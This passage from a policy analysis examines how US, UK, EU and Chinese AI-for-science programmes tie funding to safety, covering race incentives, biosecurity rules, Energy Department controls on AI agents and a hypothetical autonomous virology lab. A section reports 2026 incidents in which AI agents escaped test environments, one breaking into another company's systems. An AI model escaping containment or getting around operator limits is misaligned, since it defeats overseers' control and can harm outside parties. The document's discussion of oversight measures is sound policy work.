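In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration chose the contractor Amentum for an AI data center and energy project at its Savannah River site, according to AIP. The project may have little to do with science. In Britain, Clifford wanted the Sovereign AI Unit to help companies find sites for data centers.

Political support has the weakest evidence of the five but could have the largest effect. If faster permits let the four companies spend just 1% more in a year, the extra spending would be about $7 billion, more than all the announced federal commitments to Genesis. Nobody has shown an effect of that size.

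### How the programs use rivalry

International rivalry is most prominent in the American documents, and it remained at least as prominent as the program grew. In the White House's July release, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum wants "to win the global race for AI", and a Defense Department official says Trump has required the country to be "the dominant global leader in AI". Michael Kratsios promises discovery "at a scale no one else on the planet can match".

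But the same release also gives a reason for speed that doesn't depend on competition with other countries. Jay Bhattacharya, who runs the National Institutes of Health, says that patients with cancer or rare diseases "cannot afford to wait decades". A cure would help those patients just as much if it were developed in China.

The European Commission is more concerned about depending on foreign companies than about dominance. But its officials also talk about a race. According to Science Business, Maria Cristina Russo told the Copenhagen conference that the aim was to outpace the United States and China. The main British and Chinese documents rely less on rivalry. Clifford's case for Britain doesn't depend on coming first, and the State Council mostly cites China's domestic strengths.

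The language doesn't rule out cooperation. The Genesis order calls for officials to seek international scientific partners, and the United States has its $1 billion partnership with Japan. But Japan is an ally, and organizations that China owns or controls can't take part in the funded Genesis projects.

### Whether rivalry makes restraint costly

In the argument for speed, two countries are developing the same technology, and each can keep or drop a safeguard that takes time. A country that drops its safeguard takes the lead if the other keeps its own, and avoids falling behind if the other drops it too. Each country therefore has a reason to drop the safeguard, even if both would prefer that both kept it.

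This holds only if coming first is worth enough. A country gains by dropping the safeguard if

Δ*p* × (*F* − *S*) > *H*

where Δ*p* is the increase in its chance of coming first, *F* is the value of coming first, *S* is the value of coming second and *H* is the expected harm from going without the safeguard.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that dropping a safeguard raises a country's chance of coming first by ten percentage points and causes an expected harm of 5. If the prize is a decisive weapon, coming first might be worth 100 and coming second −100. The gain from dropping the safeguard is then 0.1 × 200, or 20, which exceeds the harm, so the country drops it. If the prize is a cancer drug, coming first might be worth 100 and coming second 90, because the second country's patients can take the drug too and it loses only some profits and jobs. The gain is then 0.1 × 10, or 1, which is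 less than the harm, so the country does better by keeping the safeguard.

The best reply to the race argument, as it applies to science, is that countries can benefit from research they didn't produce. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures were free to scientists in countries that had contributed nothing to them, so those scientists lost very little by not being first. The reply also depends on how long the safeguard takes. Two weeks of testing at the end of a three-year project would rarely change who comes first.

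But results don't always spread so easily. Companies can withhold a model or its training data, and the country that makes a discovery may keep the factories that use it. Parts of Genesis also involve weapons, and coming second in weapons research could do much more harm than losing some profits.

Frontier AI is the hardest case because the same model might help to find a drug, attack a computer network and design the next model. A government that expects frontier AI to give it a decisive military advantage will put a high value on being first, whatever it says about medicine. That may be a serious reason to move fast, but it needs evidence about security, which the example of a cancer drug doesn't provide.

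The calculation also leaves out people in other countries. If a dangerous biological design escapes, the outbreak will spread beyond the country that skipped the test. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens will set *H* too low and drop safeguards worth keeping, even when the benefit of coming first is small.

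## Do the programs make public support depend on safety?

Public support depends on some kinds of safety, but hardly ever on the safety of the AI. No program's published terms require all recipients to show that their models lack dangerous abilities before they get money, computing time or data. The conditions with real penalties mostly concern foreign influence, data security and risky biology experiments. China is the hardest to judge because its main documents contain little about the terms of individual grants.

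### Funding conditions and general laws

A funding condition applies only to people who accept public support, and they can lose that support if they break the condition, whereas a law applies regardless of who funds the work. The EU's ethics review is a funding condition, so a company that pays for its own research does not have to go through it. China's ethics measures work more like a law, since they cover universities, hospitals and companies whatever the source of their money.

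Everyone must obey export controls, so a government can't take credit for making its AI program safe just because grant holders must obey them. Laws do have the advantage of covering private laboratories that never apply for a grant.

Some American rules apply to these programs but were not written specifically for them. The DNA screening policy, for example, covers all federal life sciences funding, so it applies to a biology team in the Genesis Mission.

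Funding conditions are quick to write and undo. American nucleic acid screening rules began as voluntary guidance in 2010, became a funding requirement under President Biden and fell into doubt after Trump's order in 2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). More than 400 days after that order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, was still asking the White House whether a replacement existed. But a safeguard can survive in a funding call after the policy behind it has lost political support. The Department of Energy's call for Genesis projects still told life sciences teams to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the 2024 rules.

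The Energy Department has wide freedom to add safety conditions to Genesis awards, because most of the legal requirements for ordinary contracts and grants don't apply to the kind of agreement it uses, according to the department's *Guide to Other Transactions* (2023). But it has to write most of the conditions into each agreement.

### The four questions applied to each program

In this table, "law" marks a rule that applies with or without public funding.

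| Program | Security controls | Rules on scientists' conduct | Requirements on the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Recommends secure computing for restricted data, but binds nobody by itself | Who: institutions with federal life sciences funding. Must show: DNA comes from listed suppliers (fully in effect from October 2027). Who checks: NIST tests suppliers. Can lose: funding, and eligibility for up to five years | Who: nobody, because testing is voluntary |
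| Genesis Mission | Who: funded teams. Must show: ownership and foreign ties. Who checks: Energy Department. Can lose: payments or the award | Who: life sciences teams. Must show: their DNA suppliers declare that they screen orders. Who checks: mostly the suppliers themselves. Can lose: the clause names no penalty | Who: teams whose contract keeps an optional passage. Must show: interpretability, control and robustness, with no set test. Who checks: department staff. Can lose: a milestone payment |
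| UK AI for Science Strategy | Who: users of sensitive data. Must show: compliance with data law and cybersecurity rules. Who checks: depends on the dataset. Can lose: access, or penalties under data law | Who: universities with UKRI grants. Must show: they follow the research integrity concordat. Who checks: mostly the universities. Can lose: UKRI grants | None until the promised framework exists and a funder adopts it |
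| EU strategy and RAISE | Who: grant applicants. Must show: whether others could misuse the results. Who checks: outside experts. Can lose: the grant | Who: grant applicants. Must show: ethical risks and precautions. Who checks: outside experts. Can lose: the grant, even midway | Only what reviewers demand of a particular project |
| China's AI Plus and related plans | Who: public AI services that could influence opinion. Must show: a security assessment. Who checks: the internet regulator. Can lose: legal penalties (law) | Who: institutions doing sensitive research. Must show: ethics approval. Who checks: their own committee, plus outside experts for high-risk work. Can lose: penalties under other laws (law) | Who: the same institutions. Must show: the model is reliable and controllable, with no set test. Who checks: the same committee. Can lose: the same penalties (law) |

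The conditions generally get weaker from left to right. A Genesis team can lose its award over a scientist's foreign ties, but the standard terms don't clearly give the department grounds to stop paying if the team's model helps people design toxins.

The strongest rules on scientists' conduct also come from outside the AI programs. American biosecurity policy, European ethics review and Chinese ethics measures all cover much more than AI. The governments have set up new ways to fund AI for science but rely mostly on safety rules designed for other research.

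The Genesis call, for example, lists 41 general provisions for award holders, on subjects from drones to logos. One covers DNA screening and another safety at the department's own sites, but none of the titles refers to testing AI models. Reviewers of applied technology projects must ask whether the team has considered safety and environmental impact, which could prompt a useful discussion but isn't a test.

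The call's administrative provisions also don't apply to the national laboratories, which have their own contracts and safety rules. A new condition in the next call could therefore miss almost a third of the projects unless the department also changed those contracts.

### The Energy Department's rules for AI agents

The Genesis order set no limits on AI agents, but the Energy Department has since written some. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, an undated web page for Genesis teams, contains nine questions to answer before connecting an AI system to data or tools, followed by 12 rules. The most important for an autonomous laboratory are roughly these:

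- The computer system must block forbidden actions, because an instruction to the model such as "never delete files" is not a reliable control.
- A person must approve certain actions in advance, such as controlling equipment, sending messages to outsiders or starting an expensive computing job.
- Emergency stops and safety limits must sit in hardware or software that the AI can't change.
- Operators must be able to shut the agent down without its cooperation.
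- Before sharing a system, the team must test whether hidden instructions in a document can make the agent do something unauthorized.

This advice is good, and more specific about agents than the British, European or Chinese strategies. The department also warns that people who get constant approval requests stop reading them, so teams should limit what an agent can do instead of asking a person to approve everything.

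The guidance is weak on the last two of the four questions. The department calls its 12 points "minimum rules for every team" but names no outside checker and sets no penalty. Under the guidance, a team whose agent misbehaves should tell its own institution, not the department. The rules also focus more on what an agent is allowed to do than on what its model can do, so a chatbot with no access to tools could pass nearly every test and still explain how to make a poison.

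The department could fix part of this by making the tests a paid milestone. Under its sample contract, it must normally accept or reject each milestone within ten business days. That is little time to examine an unfamiliar model, so testers would have to start before the team submitted it.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments, in at least one case breaking into another company's systems. LawAI (2026) lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September.

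No program appears to have changed its funding terms in response. According to the department's grants listing in late August, it had last updated the Genesis call in April and the sample contracts on July 20, before most of the disclosures. It has announced no later change to the safety terms. In October, OpenAI and other companies pledged computing and other support to Genesis. Any safety terms attached to those pledges don't seem to be public.

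The Energy Department's rules for agents would address some of what went wrong, but they may not have been written in response. The page doesn't mention the incidents and uses the federal testing center's old name, so it could well have been written before the autumn.

Governments acted in other ways. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August. In October, the British government gave the AI Security Institute more money, the European Commission added advice on agents to its non-binding guidelines, and China's leaders repeated their call for monitoring and emergency response. Some of these steps were probably already under way. None of them made grants or computing time depend on how an agent behaves.

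The incidents may matter for Genesis even though, as officials might reasonably point out, they happened at AI developers and not in laboratories with public grants. Genesis gives scientists access to frontier companies' models, and some of its projects connect agents to physical equipment. An agent that gets around a restriction in a software test could try something similar in a laboratory.

### The case for conditions

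The most practical argument for safety conditions is that governments have leverage. So few applications to the main Genesis call succeeded that most universities would presumably accept a reasonable safety test to improve their chances. Conditions can also spread from one organization to the next. Fermilab's contract, for example, has a clause on Genesis work whose requirements the laboratory must include in all its subcontracts. The clause now covers matters such as data rights, but a safety test could spread in the same way.

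Data may give governments more leverage than money does. The UK government says in its strategy that it will explore letting scientists use sensitive health data on public supercomputers under strong privacy safeguards, and that it wants to define the technical controls this would need. If officials can set such controls to protect patients' privacy, they could set similar ones for data on what makes a virus more dangerous.

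A second argument is that the tools themselves can cause harm, for example by helping someone design a toxin or a pathogen. This argument is strong for parts of biology and chemistry and for agents that control equipment, but it is not a reason to test a model of quark interactions.

Supporters can also argue that an accident could destroy the benefits that governments promise by leading them to halt research. In May 2025, Trump suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, partly over fears about laboratory safety. The suspension lasts until agencies have new procedures in place, and it covers even projects that an outside review might later clear. A serious accident in an AI-run laboratory could lead to an equally broad halt, which would also affect teams that did nothing wrong.

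This last argument depends on whether the condition would prevent accidents. A form that nobody reads, for example, would take up scientists' time without protecting any research.

### Proposals from researchers and institutes

Most published proposals concern frontier developers or biosecurity, and not AI-for-science grants specifically, but several would be easy to adapt.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use such "safety cases". A team applying for a million GPU hours of public computing to train a biological model could submit a short safety case with its application and a fuller one, with test results, before releasing the model. The first would have to rely on plans and on tests of similar models, because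 the team's own model wouldn't exist yet.

**Controls on sensitive biological data.** In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argue that governments should evaluate advanced biological models and require safeguards where necessary. They would focus on models trained with very large amounts of computing power or with especially sensitive data, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to cause a pandemic. This approach suits public programs well because the funder often decides who gets the data.

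*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third would be about $98 million of the main Genesis call and about £46 million of the UK strategy's maximum. That seems too much for programs that mostly fund specialized tools. A smaller share, spent on testing biological models and laboratory agents, would be easier to justify.

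After the summer's disclosures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". He wants mandatory incident reporting, backed by powers to investigate serious incidents (LawAI). Genesis contracts already require recipients to report injuries and anything likely to attract media attention. One more sentence in the contracts would extend that requirement to AI agents that act outside their permissions.

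Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed outside assessors for DNA screening, and similar assessors could also test AI agents. They would need enough expertise to find real weaknesses, and people with that expertise are scarce and expensive.

The proposals work best together. A team could write an impressive safety case that no qualified expert reads, and even a funder with good testers needs incident reports to learn what the tests missed.

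### The case against conditions

Most of the funded tools are specialized and fairly harmless, which is a good argument against testing everything. Of the eight larger Genesis projects described earlier, the enzyme project is the clearest candidate for a test of dangerous abilities. The RNA database and the search for new molecules might need a quick check. The geothermal agents and the autonomous particle accelerators need tests of whether operators can keep them under control. The other three projects probably need neither kind of test.

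A specialized tool isn't necessarily safe. For example, a model that only designs proteins could be more useful to someone making a toxin than a chatbot that can discuss anything. Many projects are harmless, which is a reason to sort applications by risk rather than drop safety conditions. Sorting might take a reviewer a few minutes per application.

Opponents can also argue that delay leads to deaths. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new drug-design tool will lead to medicines that save 10,000 people a year, and that a safety test delays those medicines by two weeks. About 380 people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that someone could misuse the tool to start a pandemic that kills a million people. The test is then worth the delay if it lowers the chance of that pandemic by more than about 1 in 2,600.

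Nobody knows the real numbers, but by this calculation, whether a test justifies a delay depends on the tool. A test would have to be extremely effective to justify delaying a tool that is very unlikely to cause a pandemic. For a model that can redesign viruses, a reduction of 1 in 2,600 seems plausible. The delay can also be much shorter than the test, because testers could do a lot of work while the grant is being processed. Horizon Europe, for example, normally takes about eight months from a call's deadline to a signed grant agreement.

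Another objection is that separate agencies already test frontier models. It would be wasteful for 278 research teams to test the same commercial model, so if the AI Security Institute or its American counterpart has tested it, an applicant should be able to refer to the result. However, these agencies concentrate on frontier models, and a bad result has no automatic effect on a grant. The AI Security Institute's containment failure also shows that testing powerful agents is risky, so governments shouldn't assume the risk is under control just because a testing agency exists.

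The strongest objection to safety conditions is probably that companies can refuse them. The largest AI companies don't need public grants, and a company that finds the terms too strict can do the same work with its own money and fewer safeguards. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that private and academic platforms built outside the federal system may escape federal oversight entirely.

However, many companies do accept demanding terms. Companies are the largest group of participants in the July projects, despite the rules on cost-sharing and intellectual property. Wagner notes that any company that receives an award, or part of another team's award, has to negotiate an agreement with the department. That negotiation is a natural time for officials to discuss safety, even with a small partner in a university's project.

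The large companies want things other than grants, such as access to laboratories and a good relationship with the government. An article on the website of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory DNA screening helps responsible companies, because rivals that refuse to comply lose access to the world's largest market. This argument is weaker for grant conditions, because a company that turns down a grant can still sell to everyone else. Funding conditions are therefore useful for universities, start-ups and shared public laboratories, but they can't replace a law for wealthy companies.

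### A condition on an autonomous biology laboratory

The best existing model for such a condition is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House released on July 28, 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a virus or other biological agent more dangerous. Scientists can still do research that might have this effect, but only after an outside review concludes that it doesn't meet the definition. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas officials must now consider the possible consequences of the research.

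Suppose a university wants federal money for an autonomous laboratory. An AI agent will redesign the outer shell of a harmless virus so it can carry gene therapy into lung cells. Robots will make and test each version, and the agent will use the results to choose the next one.

**Application.** Changing which tissues or species a virus can infect is one of the seven outcomes the policy covers. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the project could be dangerous, and a university official must certify the application under penalty of law. A committee of at least five experts helps weigh the risks and benefits. A condition on the AI would add a short safety case that lists the viruses and changes the agent may work with, explains what stops it from going further, and describes how the team will test those limits.

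If the agency is interested, it sends the full risk assessment to an independent review body, which should normally respond within 90 days. During the same 90 days, AI testers could try to get a prototype of the agent to propose a forbidden change, so their work need not add any delay.

In the contract, the agency makes the safety plan a term of the award. The extra condition would make the Energy Department's advice on agents binding. The robots' control software, not the AI, would reject any design outside the approved range. The team would first have to test the whole system on harmless materials, and it wouldn't get its next payment until the system passed.

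**Operation.** One night the agent proposes a version that might also spread more easily between people. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientists must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours, but they can do this only if somebody notices. The Liverpool robot chemist ran 86 experiments a day. Biology is usually slower, but a laboratory working at that pace would run about 31,000 experiments between the yearly checks that the policy requires from the university's committee. With the extra condition, the software would block the design before a robot made it, alert a scientist and save a record for the agency.

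If the scientists report the problem promptly, they can work with the agency to change the safety plan. If they fail to recognize and report dangerous research, they and the university can lose their current funding and their eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Under the extra condition, the agency would also penalize a team that switched off the software limits, even if nothing dangerous happened. It could withhold the next payment and suspend the team's access to public computers until an outside tester had checked the repaired system.

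The process is weakest at the start, because it depends on the lead scientist recognizing the danger. Agencies review the answers for proposals they are considering, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, but a scientist who answers "no" by mistake could still get through. Requiring a safety case for every autonomous biology laboratory would help, because the team would have to submit one whatever the answer to the first question.

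Much of the existing policy isn't in effect yet. NIH announced the policy's release in July, but agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed guidance, and the funding suspension stays in force until they have written it and set up the reviews. A company that builds the same laboratory with its own money doesn't have to follow the policy. The government "strongly encourages" such companies to adopt similar oversight and warns that not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds.
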